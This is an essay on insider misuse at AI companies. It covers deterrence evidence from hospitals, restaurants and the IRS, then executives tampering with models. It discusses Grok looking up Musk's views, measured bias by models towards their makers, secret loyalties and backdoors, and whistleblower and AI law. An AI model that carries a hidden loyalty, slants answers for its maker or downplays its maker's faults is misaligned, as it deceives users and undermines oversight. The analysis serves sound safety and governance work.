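
### An email on the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 medical staff at a large American academic medical centre who opened patients' records without permission between 1 January and 31 July 2018. None was treating the patient concerned. The hospital's monitoring system flagged each of them, and reviewers later confirmed that every access was a breach.

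The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It disciplined nobody until the trial ended. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, includes a sample email in which the hospital named the patient and the date, said that the privacy office was investigating a potential breach, and asked the recipient to answer several questions within five days.

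| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who offended again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| To another patient's record | 0 | 13 |

Jiang and colleagues call the email 95 per cent effective because 2 per cent is about one-twentieth of 40 per cent. In the group that received no email, 27 per cent of the repeat accesses came within ten days of the first, so a slower warning would have come too late to prevent many of them.

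The trial measured whether people who had already offended did so again, which tests what criminologists call specific deterrence. A company that wants to prevent first offences needs general deterrence, which affects people who have not been caught. The monitoring system was already running when the 444 first offended, so it had not deterred them, and the trial does not estimate how many of their colleagues it did deter.

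Nearly all the repeat accesses also concerned the same patient as before. Many may have come from staff following the treatment of a relative or friend, which the hospital prohibited without prior written authorisation. Some of them may not have known the rule or taken it seriously until they got the email. If so, the email worked partly by informing staff rather than threatening them, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. The trial also provides little evidence on whether a warned employee would go on to snoop on somebody else. All 13 accesses to other patients' records were in the unwarned group, which would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 times if 13 different people made them, but half the time if one person made them all.

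The trial's lead sponsor, according to its registry entry, was Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring and so also had a commercial interest in the result. Nick Culbertson, one of the three researchers, was the company's chief executive, and the company promotes the 95 per cent figure on its page about the study. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Culbertson (2020) described its product as artificial intelligence that audits how every user accesses health records. UNMC's *New tool monitors who’s accessing patient charts* announces that a Nebraska hospital system has adopted it.

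The published paper is careless in places. It calls the trial nonrandomised but says that the hospital "randomly selected" the staff who got the email, and the registry entry calls it a randomised trial. Neither explains how the staff were chosen. The paper's description of its statistics includes an unrelated sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs. The registry entry also sets a 12-week period for counting repeat offences, whereas the paper counts them until the end of July. This makes little difference, because leaving out the 56 that came after 90 days still leaves 270 in the unwarned group and four in the warned group.

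The effect is too large to be explained by which staff got the email. Of the 94 people who offended again, only four had been warned, compared with about 46 if the email had done nothing. For selection to produce that gap, somebody would have had to predict who would reoffend and leave almost all of them out of the warned group. It is more plausible that some warned staff carried on in ways the system could not detect, for example by asking a colleague to look. But most of the effect is probably real, and the hospital only had to send one email per person.

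### What employees say they would do

Surveys can include staff who have never been caught. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, analysed questionnaires from 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital. The staff used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as "If I don't follow EMR [electronic medical records] privacy policies, I will be penalized". They also rated how closely the hospital monitored them and how strongly they intended to follow the policy.

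With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived certainty of punishment was associated with a rise of 0.36 standard deviations in the intention to comply. The figure was 0.16 for severity and 0.41 for monitoring. The association with certainty was somewhat weaker among staff who thought the hospital monitored them closely.

This fits the research on crime, but stated intentions are much weaker evidence than behaviour. Someone who snoops has good reason to promise compliance, even on an anonymous form. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement will report both fear of punishment and good intentions, so the two may correlate in the answers even if they are unrelated. The hospital gave the forms only to departments that were willing to take part. Even a real change in beliefs may not alter conduct. In one study Nagin reviews, young American men thought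 jail for car theft was 5 percentage points more likely once they reached the age of adult penalties, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Many employees may never weigh the chance of an audit. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a companion survey of 312 staff, found that people who followed the privacy policy out of habit were more likely to say they would go on following it. If people comply mostly out of habit, training and convenient tools might help more than threats. This survey has the same weaknesses as the first.

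*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation with compliance was 0.33 for the certainty of formal punishment, 0.29 for its severity and 0.22 for its speed. Differences in perceived certainty therefore account for about 11 per cent of the variation in compliance. The margins of error for certainty and severity overlap, so it is much less clear in offices than in criminology that certainty matters more. Only four of the studies measured speed. A paper on deterrence from the research company NSI (2024) instead ranks speed above severity.

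The severity of punishment mattered more in studies of malicious or partly malicious behaviour (0.40) than in studies of harmless lapses and general compliance (0.24). This is weak evidence that harsh penalties deter thieves, because Trang and Brendel classified only one study as fully malicious, and it was about computer abuse, which is very different from espionage. They also left out experiments, so their figures show that people who fear punishment report better behaviour but don't establish that the fear causes it.

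### Theft in 392 restaurants

Better evidence on general deterrence comes from American restaurants, where waiters can steal by cancelling a sale after the customer has paid in cash. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that reported blatant cases to managers every week. The supplier's travel schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting.

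Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 per cent, from an average of about $108 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because staff needed time to learn that managers were reading the reports. Weekly revenue rose by about $2,975, or 7 per cent. Waiters may have sold more to make up for lost income, or they may also have stopped thefts the software had never detected. The rise in revenue makes it unlikely that they simply switched to cleverer methods.

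Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft in the earlier data were more likely to leave, but managers seem to have fired few people. Pierce and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Nagin and others at call centres, in which some workers, but not all, made fewer false reports of donations when the risk of audit was higher.

The restaurants' 22 per cent fall is much smaller than the hospital's 95 per cent, but it is more relevant to an AI company because the restaurants monitored everybody, not just people they had caught. The comparison is still loose, because waiters steal small amounts many times and can learn from experience that monitoring works, whereas an engineer might copy a model's weights only once.

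### What happens to tax staff who are caught

At the IRS, unauthorised access to tax records can bring a year in prison and unauthorised disclosure five, but prosecution is rare. GAO reports that between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, prosecutors accepted 35 of the 2,043 cases (1.7 per cent) that the Treasury's inspector general for tax referred to them. Of those 35, 24 ended in a guilty outcome.

The agency itself punished most of the people it found responsible:

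| Outcome | Employees | Share of the 462 proven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 243 | 53% |
| Removal | 105 | 23% |
| Resignation | 35 | 8% |
| Other, such as a reprimand or caution | 79 | 17% |

IRS employees lost their jobs or days or weeks of pay in more than 82 per cent of proven violations. All 27 people who both opened and disclosed records without permission were suspended or removed, or resigned. For most IRS staff, the credible threat is punishment by their employer rather than by the courts.

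IRS policy generally requires managers to propose removal for wilful unauthorised access, but they removed fewer than a quarter of violators. Some cases involved staff who had opened their own or a relative's records, for which the suggested penalty starts at a 14-day suspension. Managers may also be reluctant to dismiss someone for looking once at a neighbour's file. If so, a harsher official penalty could make them less likely to impose it, and the expected penalty, pF, might not rise.

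If the IRS proves only one violation in five, as the earlier estimates assumed, a violator has about a 6 per cent chance of removal or resignation (0.2 × 140/462). That is 30 times the 1 in 500 chance that should deter the curious support worker in the first example. Clerks who look anyway must think the risk is far lower than it is, or not think about it. In either case, reminding staff of actual dismissals would probably deter more of them than increasing the penalty would.

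The average IRS case took 464 days, including 254 for the inspector general's investigation and most of the rest for the agency's own decision. The hospital sent its email the same night. An AI company could copy the hospital by automatically asking any employee who opens a user's conversation without a matching complaint to explain why. The employee would learn within hours that the system had flagged the access. An honest person could answer in a minute, so the company could send a question for every alarm, including the many false ones, and reserve full investigations for poor answers.

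### Whom the threat reaches

The same audit can affect people very differently because B and F vary so much. The dollar figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Person | Gain (B) | Cost if punished (F) | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker curious about an ex-partner | $200 | $100,000 | above 0.2% |
| Engineer tempted to take files for a future job | $50,000 | $500,000 | above 10% |
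| The same engineer after resigning | $50,000 | $100,000 | above 50% |
| Agent of a foreign state with a refuge abroad | $5 million | $1 million | none is high enough |

Deterrence should work best on insiders who act out of curiosity, and they account for most recorded misuse. Opportunists are harder to deter, but a company that checks every copy of its weights might well deter them too. Linwei Ding was probably an opportunist, and the way he disguised his uploads suggests that he thought he could keep his chance of being caught low.

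People who are about to leave their jobs have much less to fear from an audit, because dismissal no longer matters to them. The 380 IRS employees who left before the agency decided their cases escaped its discipline unless it later rehired them. People who leave can still be sued or prosecuted, but federal prosecutors turned down more than 98 per cent of the referrals from the tax inspectors. Prosecutors would surely take the theft of a frontier model more seriously, but the thief may leave the country before they can act.

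A foreign intelligence service can raise the payoff (B) with money, lower the punishment (F) by promising a new life abroad, and lower the chance of detection (p) by teaching its recruit how to avoid the logs. For people who act from conviction, F may matter little. The threat of prison did not stop Charles Littlejohn from leaking tax returns. Audits can still catch such people, but a company shouldn't rely on the prospect of an audit to deter them.

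Deterrence also depends on the type of misuse. An insider who knows that poisoned documents leave only an ordinary log entry will estimate that p is close to zero.

### Trust and whistleblowing

Monitoring and investigations can both harm honest staff. Kuo and colleagues' deterrence survey cites earlier research in which visible monitoring reduced employees' trust in the organisation and worsened their attitudes to their jobs. They recommend monitoring medical records no more than the regulations require. Half of the cases the IRS closed ended without proof, and some of the employees involved must have spent more than a year under suspicion for something they had not done. An AI researcher who resents such treatment can easily find work at a competitor, or may stay and remain resentful, which is itself a motive for misuse.

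Sales and tips at the restaurants rose after monitoring began, which is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions about monitoring. But waiters earned more when they sold more. Researchers get no such reward under closer surveillance, and they may respond by sharing less with colleagues.

Broad monitoring could deter a hesitant whistleblower more easily than a well-paid thief. An employee who copies evidence of a concealed safety failure for a regulator usually gains nothing personally, so even a small chance of dismissal may outweigh any personal benefit. Someone with strong convictions may go ahead anyway, but someone who is worried and unsure whether the law protects them is more likely to stay silent.

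A company can limit this harm by closely auditing access to weights and users' conversations while monitoring ordinary internal documents less. It can also tell staff exactly what it records and avoid monitoring their communications with regulators and lawyers. Some business plans and research ideas would then be easier to steal, but a regulator would be more likely to hear about a dangerous model from the people who built it.

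## When the insider is in charge

Access limits, logs and audits depend on someone other than the insider to grant access, read the logs and decide the punishment. At an AI company, those people ultimately work for the chief executive. Misuse has so far meant using authorised access for a purpose the authorisation does not cover, and it isn't obvious how that definition applies to the person who grants the authorisation.

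### Whose permission counts

A company's published rules are a suitable test of whether employees have misused their access, but they work less well for an executive who owns the company and can often rewrite them. xAI applied this test to the employee who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, saying the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" (Newsday, 2025).

In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his (WUSF, 2025). The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, the updates had moved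 more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. The employee who steered Grok's political answers in May bypassed a review to do it, but an owner doesn't need to if the reviewers approve whatever he wants.

The law is a second possible standard. A chief executive who secretly trained the company's product to serve their private interests would probably breach the legal duties that officers owe the company. But the board and shareholders are the main enforcers of those duties, so a founder who controls both faces little risk. The main US computer-crime law is untested even against ordinary staff who tamper with models. Much of what users would object to, such as slanting a chatbot's political answers, is probably legal in the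 United States.

The third test compares what an executive does with what the company has told users and the public. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar distinction between open and secret loyalties. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can perhaps deal with a loyalty that a company states openly. For example, customers who know that a chatbot favours its owner can choose another. A secret loyalty is designed to escape these checks.

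| Case | Breaks the company's rules? | Breaks the law? | Contradicts what users were told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee bypasses review to change a chatbot's instructions | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| An owner publicly orders different answers | Not if the owner sets the rules | Probably not | Partly, if the company advertises neutrality |
| A chief executive secretly trains a model to favour them | Only if the rules bind the chief executive | Perhaps, as a breach of duty to the company | Yes |
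| A company openly sells a partisan chatbot | No | No | No |

The third test gives the most sensible results for changes to a model's behaviour, but "truth-seeking" is vague enough to cover almost anything, and a company can bury a disclosure in its terms of service. The test also does little to settle whether a founder may take a copy of the weights to a new venture, because companies have usually told users nothing about that. The answer depends instead on whether the board agreed.

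### Why executives are the hardest insiders to stop

Banerjee and Aarne supply the first three premises of the argument, and the fourth connects them to the safeguards described earlier:

1. Executives can often override security controls.
2. They can present unusual access as a business need.
3. They can influence the reviews that might expose them.
4. Every safeguard depends on at least one person whom the insider cannot override, mislead or influence.

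It follows that safeguards good enough to stop an engineer may fail against an executive.

The first premise describes how most companies work, but a company can change it. If copying the weights takes two cryptographic keys and the chief executive holds neither, rank alone isn't enough to get a copy. The second premise is weaker than it looks. A chief executive has less reason than a researcher to open a checkpoint, so the request should seem odder, and it succeeds mainly because subordinates are reluctant to question it. The third premise is the strongest, since executives control the budgets and careers of the people who would investigate them. That makes punishment less likely, which weakens deterrence.

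Banerjee writes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that senior executives can use models without safety filters and will be among the last people AI replaces. By contrast, an engineer who planted a secret loyalty in a model might have left the company by the time the model could act on it. Banerjee and Aarne also expect the temptation to misuse a model to grow when it suddenly becomes far more capable, because a chief executive could use it to shape public policy or pursue private interests.

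Executives are a particular concern because they could do more harm than their staff and would be harder to catch, but this doesn't mean they are more dishonest. Managers at the IRS committed violations roughly in proportion to their numbers, and Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers.

### How many people would have to help

An executive who wanted to tamper with a model would normally need engineers to do it, and engineers can refuse or tell somebody. If k people have to help and each independently has a probability q of refusing or reporting, the chance that all of them go along is

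(1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that any one participant stops the scheme, is 10 per cent (an invented figure), a scheme that needs 20 people has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 81 per cent for one that needs two. The need for many participants is therefore a real protection as long as training a frontier model takes large teams. That protection weakens if, as Banerjee expects, the attacker can hand the difficult work to an AI research assistant.

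The formula also assumes that helpers are a random sample who understand what they are doing. An executive can pick loyal ones and give each a harmless-looking part of the job. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent. For years the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then, which is very close to a backdoor. A number of engineers and managers knew, but the scheme came to light because outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. At Theranos, a blood-testing company they also cite, two young employees took their concerns to regulators, and their accounts helped bring the company down.

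Staff can also use their power to protect an executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that suspected an executive of tampering with a model would have to consider that staff might react the same way, although the Altman dispute was not about tampering.

### The chatbot that looked up its owner's views

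xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Of the 64 citations Grok gave, 54 referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). It answered "Israel".

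The programmer Willison got the same result on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on X, his social network, for mentions of Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The news site TechCrunch saw similar behaviour on other contested topics. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) noted that a question about the best type of mango did not trigger this behaviour.

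The headlines overstated how consistent the pattern was. Another user reported that Grok had instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides.

Willison also got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk. The prompt's instruction for controversial questions was to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that Musk's view was relevant when somebody asked for its opinion. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

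xAI's explanation was much the same. On 15 July it said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The evidence favours xAI's account. Someone trying to plant a covert loyalty would hardly want the searches displayed to users, and a planted loyalty would probably not disappear when "you" was changed to "one" in the question. But a company can also put a preference in places other than the system prompt. In a note added to the prompt by 13 July, xAI said it was working on a fix to "the underlying model", which suggests that the tendency lay at least partly in the weights. Training that rewarded agreement with Musk could have produced the tendency, and so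 could training that merely taught the model who made it. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests.

The case doesn't show intent, and on this evidence it isn't executive misuse. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls it an illustration, "whether deliberate or not", of what undisclosed favouritism can look like in a deployed model. The illustration is fair because users would have had the same experience either way.

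### Testing models for loyalty to their makers

A slight bias in wording would not be visible to users the way Grok's on-screen searches were. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this kind of bias by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that were bad for one of those companies. They used 25 prompts, and other AI models scored each answer on a five-point scale for how favourable it was.

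Some models are kinder to everybody, and some stories are worse than others. To allow for this, the researchers modelled each score as

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θχ + error,

where χ is +½ if the story concerns the model's own maker and −½ if it doesn't. The number θ is therefore the extra kindness a model shows its maker. A value of 1 would mean the best possible treatment for its maker and the worst for everyone else.

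| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from the first four companies clearly favoured their makers. The effect was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI, the latter too small to notice in a single conversation. Grok 4.3 was given Willison's account of the Musk searches and asked how a user should respond. In one answer, it recommended no changes and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk".

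The researchers registered their method in advance, and the result is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear whether the bias was intended. Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which can overlap. A company may have trained the bias deliberately, or caused it by accident, for example by training on employees' writing about their employer. Or the model may have inferred on its own that protecting its maker is useful. The newest models were the least biased at all four companies, perhaps because developers are improving them or because newer models are better at recognising a test.

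The study also gives reason for caution about published behaviour specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should act. OpenAI's specification prohibits its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, yet the models showed some bias. Finke and Casper found no statement from Google or Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest, and those companies' models showed no bias. A specification can even contain a conflict of interest, as Anthropic's does by requiring Claude to be even-handed on political topics and also "quite cautious" about harming Anthropic, including its reputation.

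Specifications are still worth having because they give outsiders a specific promise to test instead of a vague complaint about bias. Finke and Casper suggest adding an explicit rule that models should be impartial about their makers and disclose the conflict of interest. But outside tests work best on behaviour that appears often, and would probably miss a loyalty that appears only under a rare condition. Only people or records inside the company could show who put it there.

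### Protecting the people who report

Executives can use financial threats to discourage reporting. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

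California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, partly addresses the problem of an insider in charge. It added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Companies may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors every quarter on the reports it receives. The company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it, which is one of the few provisions in AI law written for cases where the suspect is a company leader.

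The act, however, protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who prepares training data may not qualify. It also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. An employee ordered to bias a chatbot towards the chief executive's politics would struggle to show a risk of harm on that scale. General employment law might help, but only if the order was illegal.

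### What the laws require about insiders

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown (2025). They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. Delaney and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text. Both laws require developers to follow the framework they publish, but neither sets a minimum standard for it, so a developer could comply while promising little about insiders.

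Companies must also send California a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to the weights, or a secret change to them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a backdoor before anyone used it would therefore not have to report it as a critical safety incident of this kind.

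The word "unauthorised" is also a problem. If the chief executive ordered the change, the company could argue that it was authorised, and the law does not settle whose permission counts.

An earlier version of SB 53 might have helped when the insider is in charge. It would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final act, developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

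The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. They must also give the EU's AI Office a description of all their security measures and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues consider it less clear that the European rules cover models used only inside a company.

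### Evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss

Lawmakers without such powers can only ask companies for information. In July 2025, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had introduced after the May incident. The letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), did not oblige the company to answer.

Three major proposals before Congress in late 2026 would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

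| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act is most relevant to executives, because someone on the premises could notice an override that never appears in a published report. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

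An outside evaluator's value would depend on what they could see without the chief executive's consent. If they held the latest hash of the access log, could open training records and could compare the deployed weights with the signed checkpoint, they could check an executive's explanation without relying on the company's word. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies adopt "zero-trust" rules for access to training, under which nobody, including executives, gets access on rank alone. An outside evaluator could check that the company applies those rules to the executives who set them.

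Government evaluators also have superiors. The Commerce Department belongs to the executive branch, which Dillingham and colleagues consider badly placed to look for loyalties to its own leaders. The government also has considerable leverage over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, and the Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need. Dillingham and colleagues argue that a company hoping for approval or a contract might bias its model without being ordered to. They propose an evaluator that would report to Congress, a role that none of the Commerce Department regulators in the three bills would fill.
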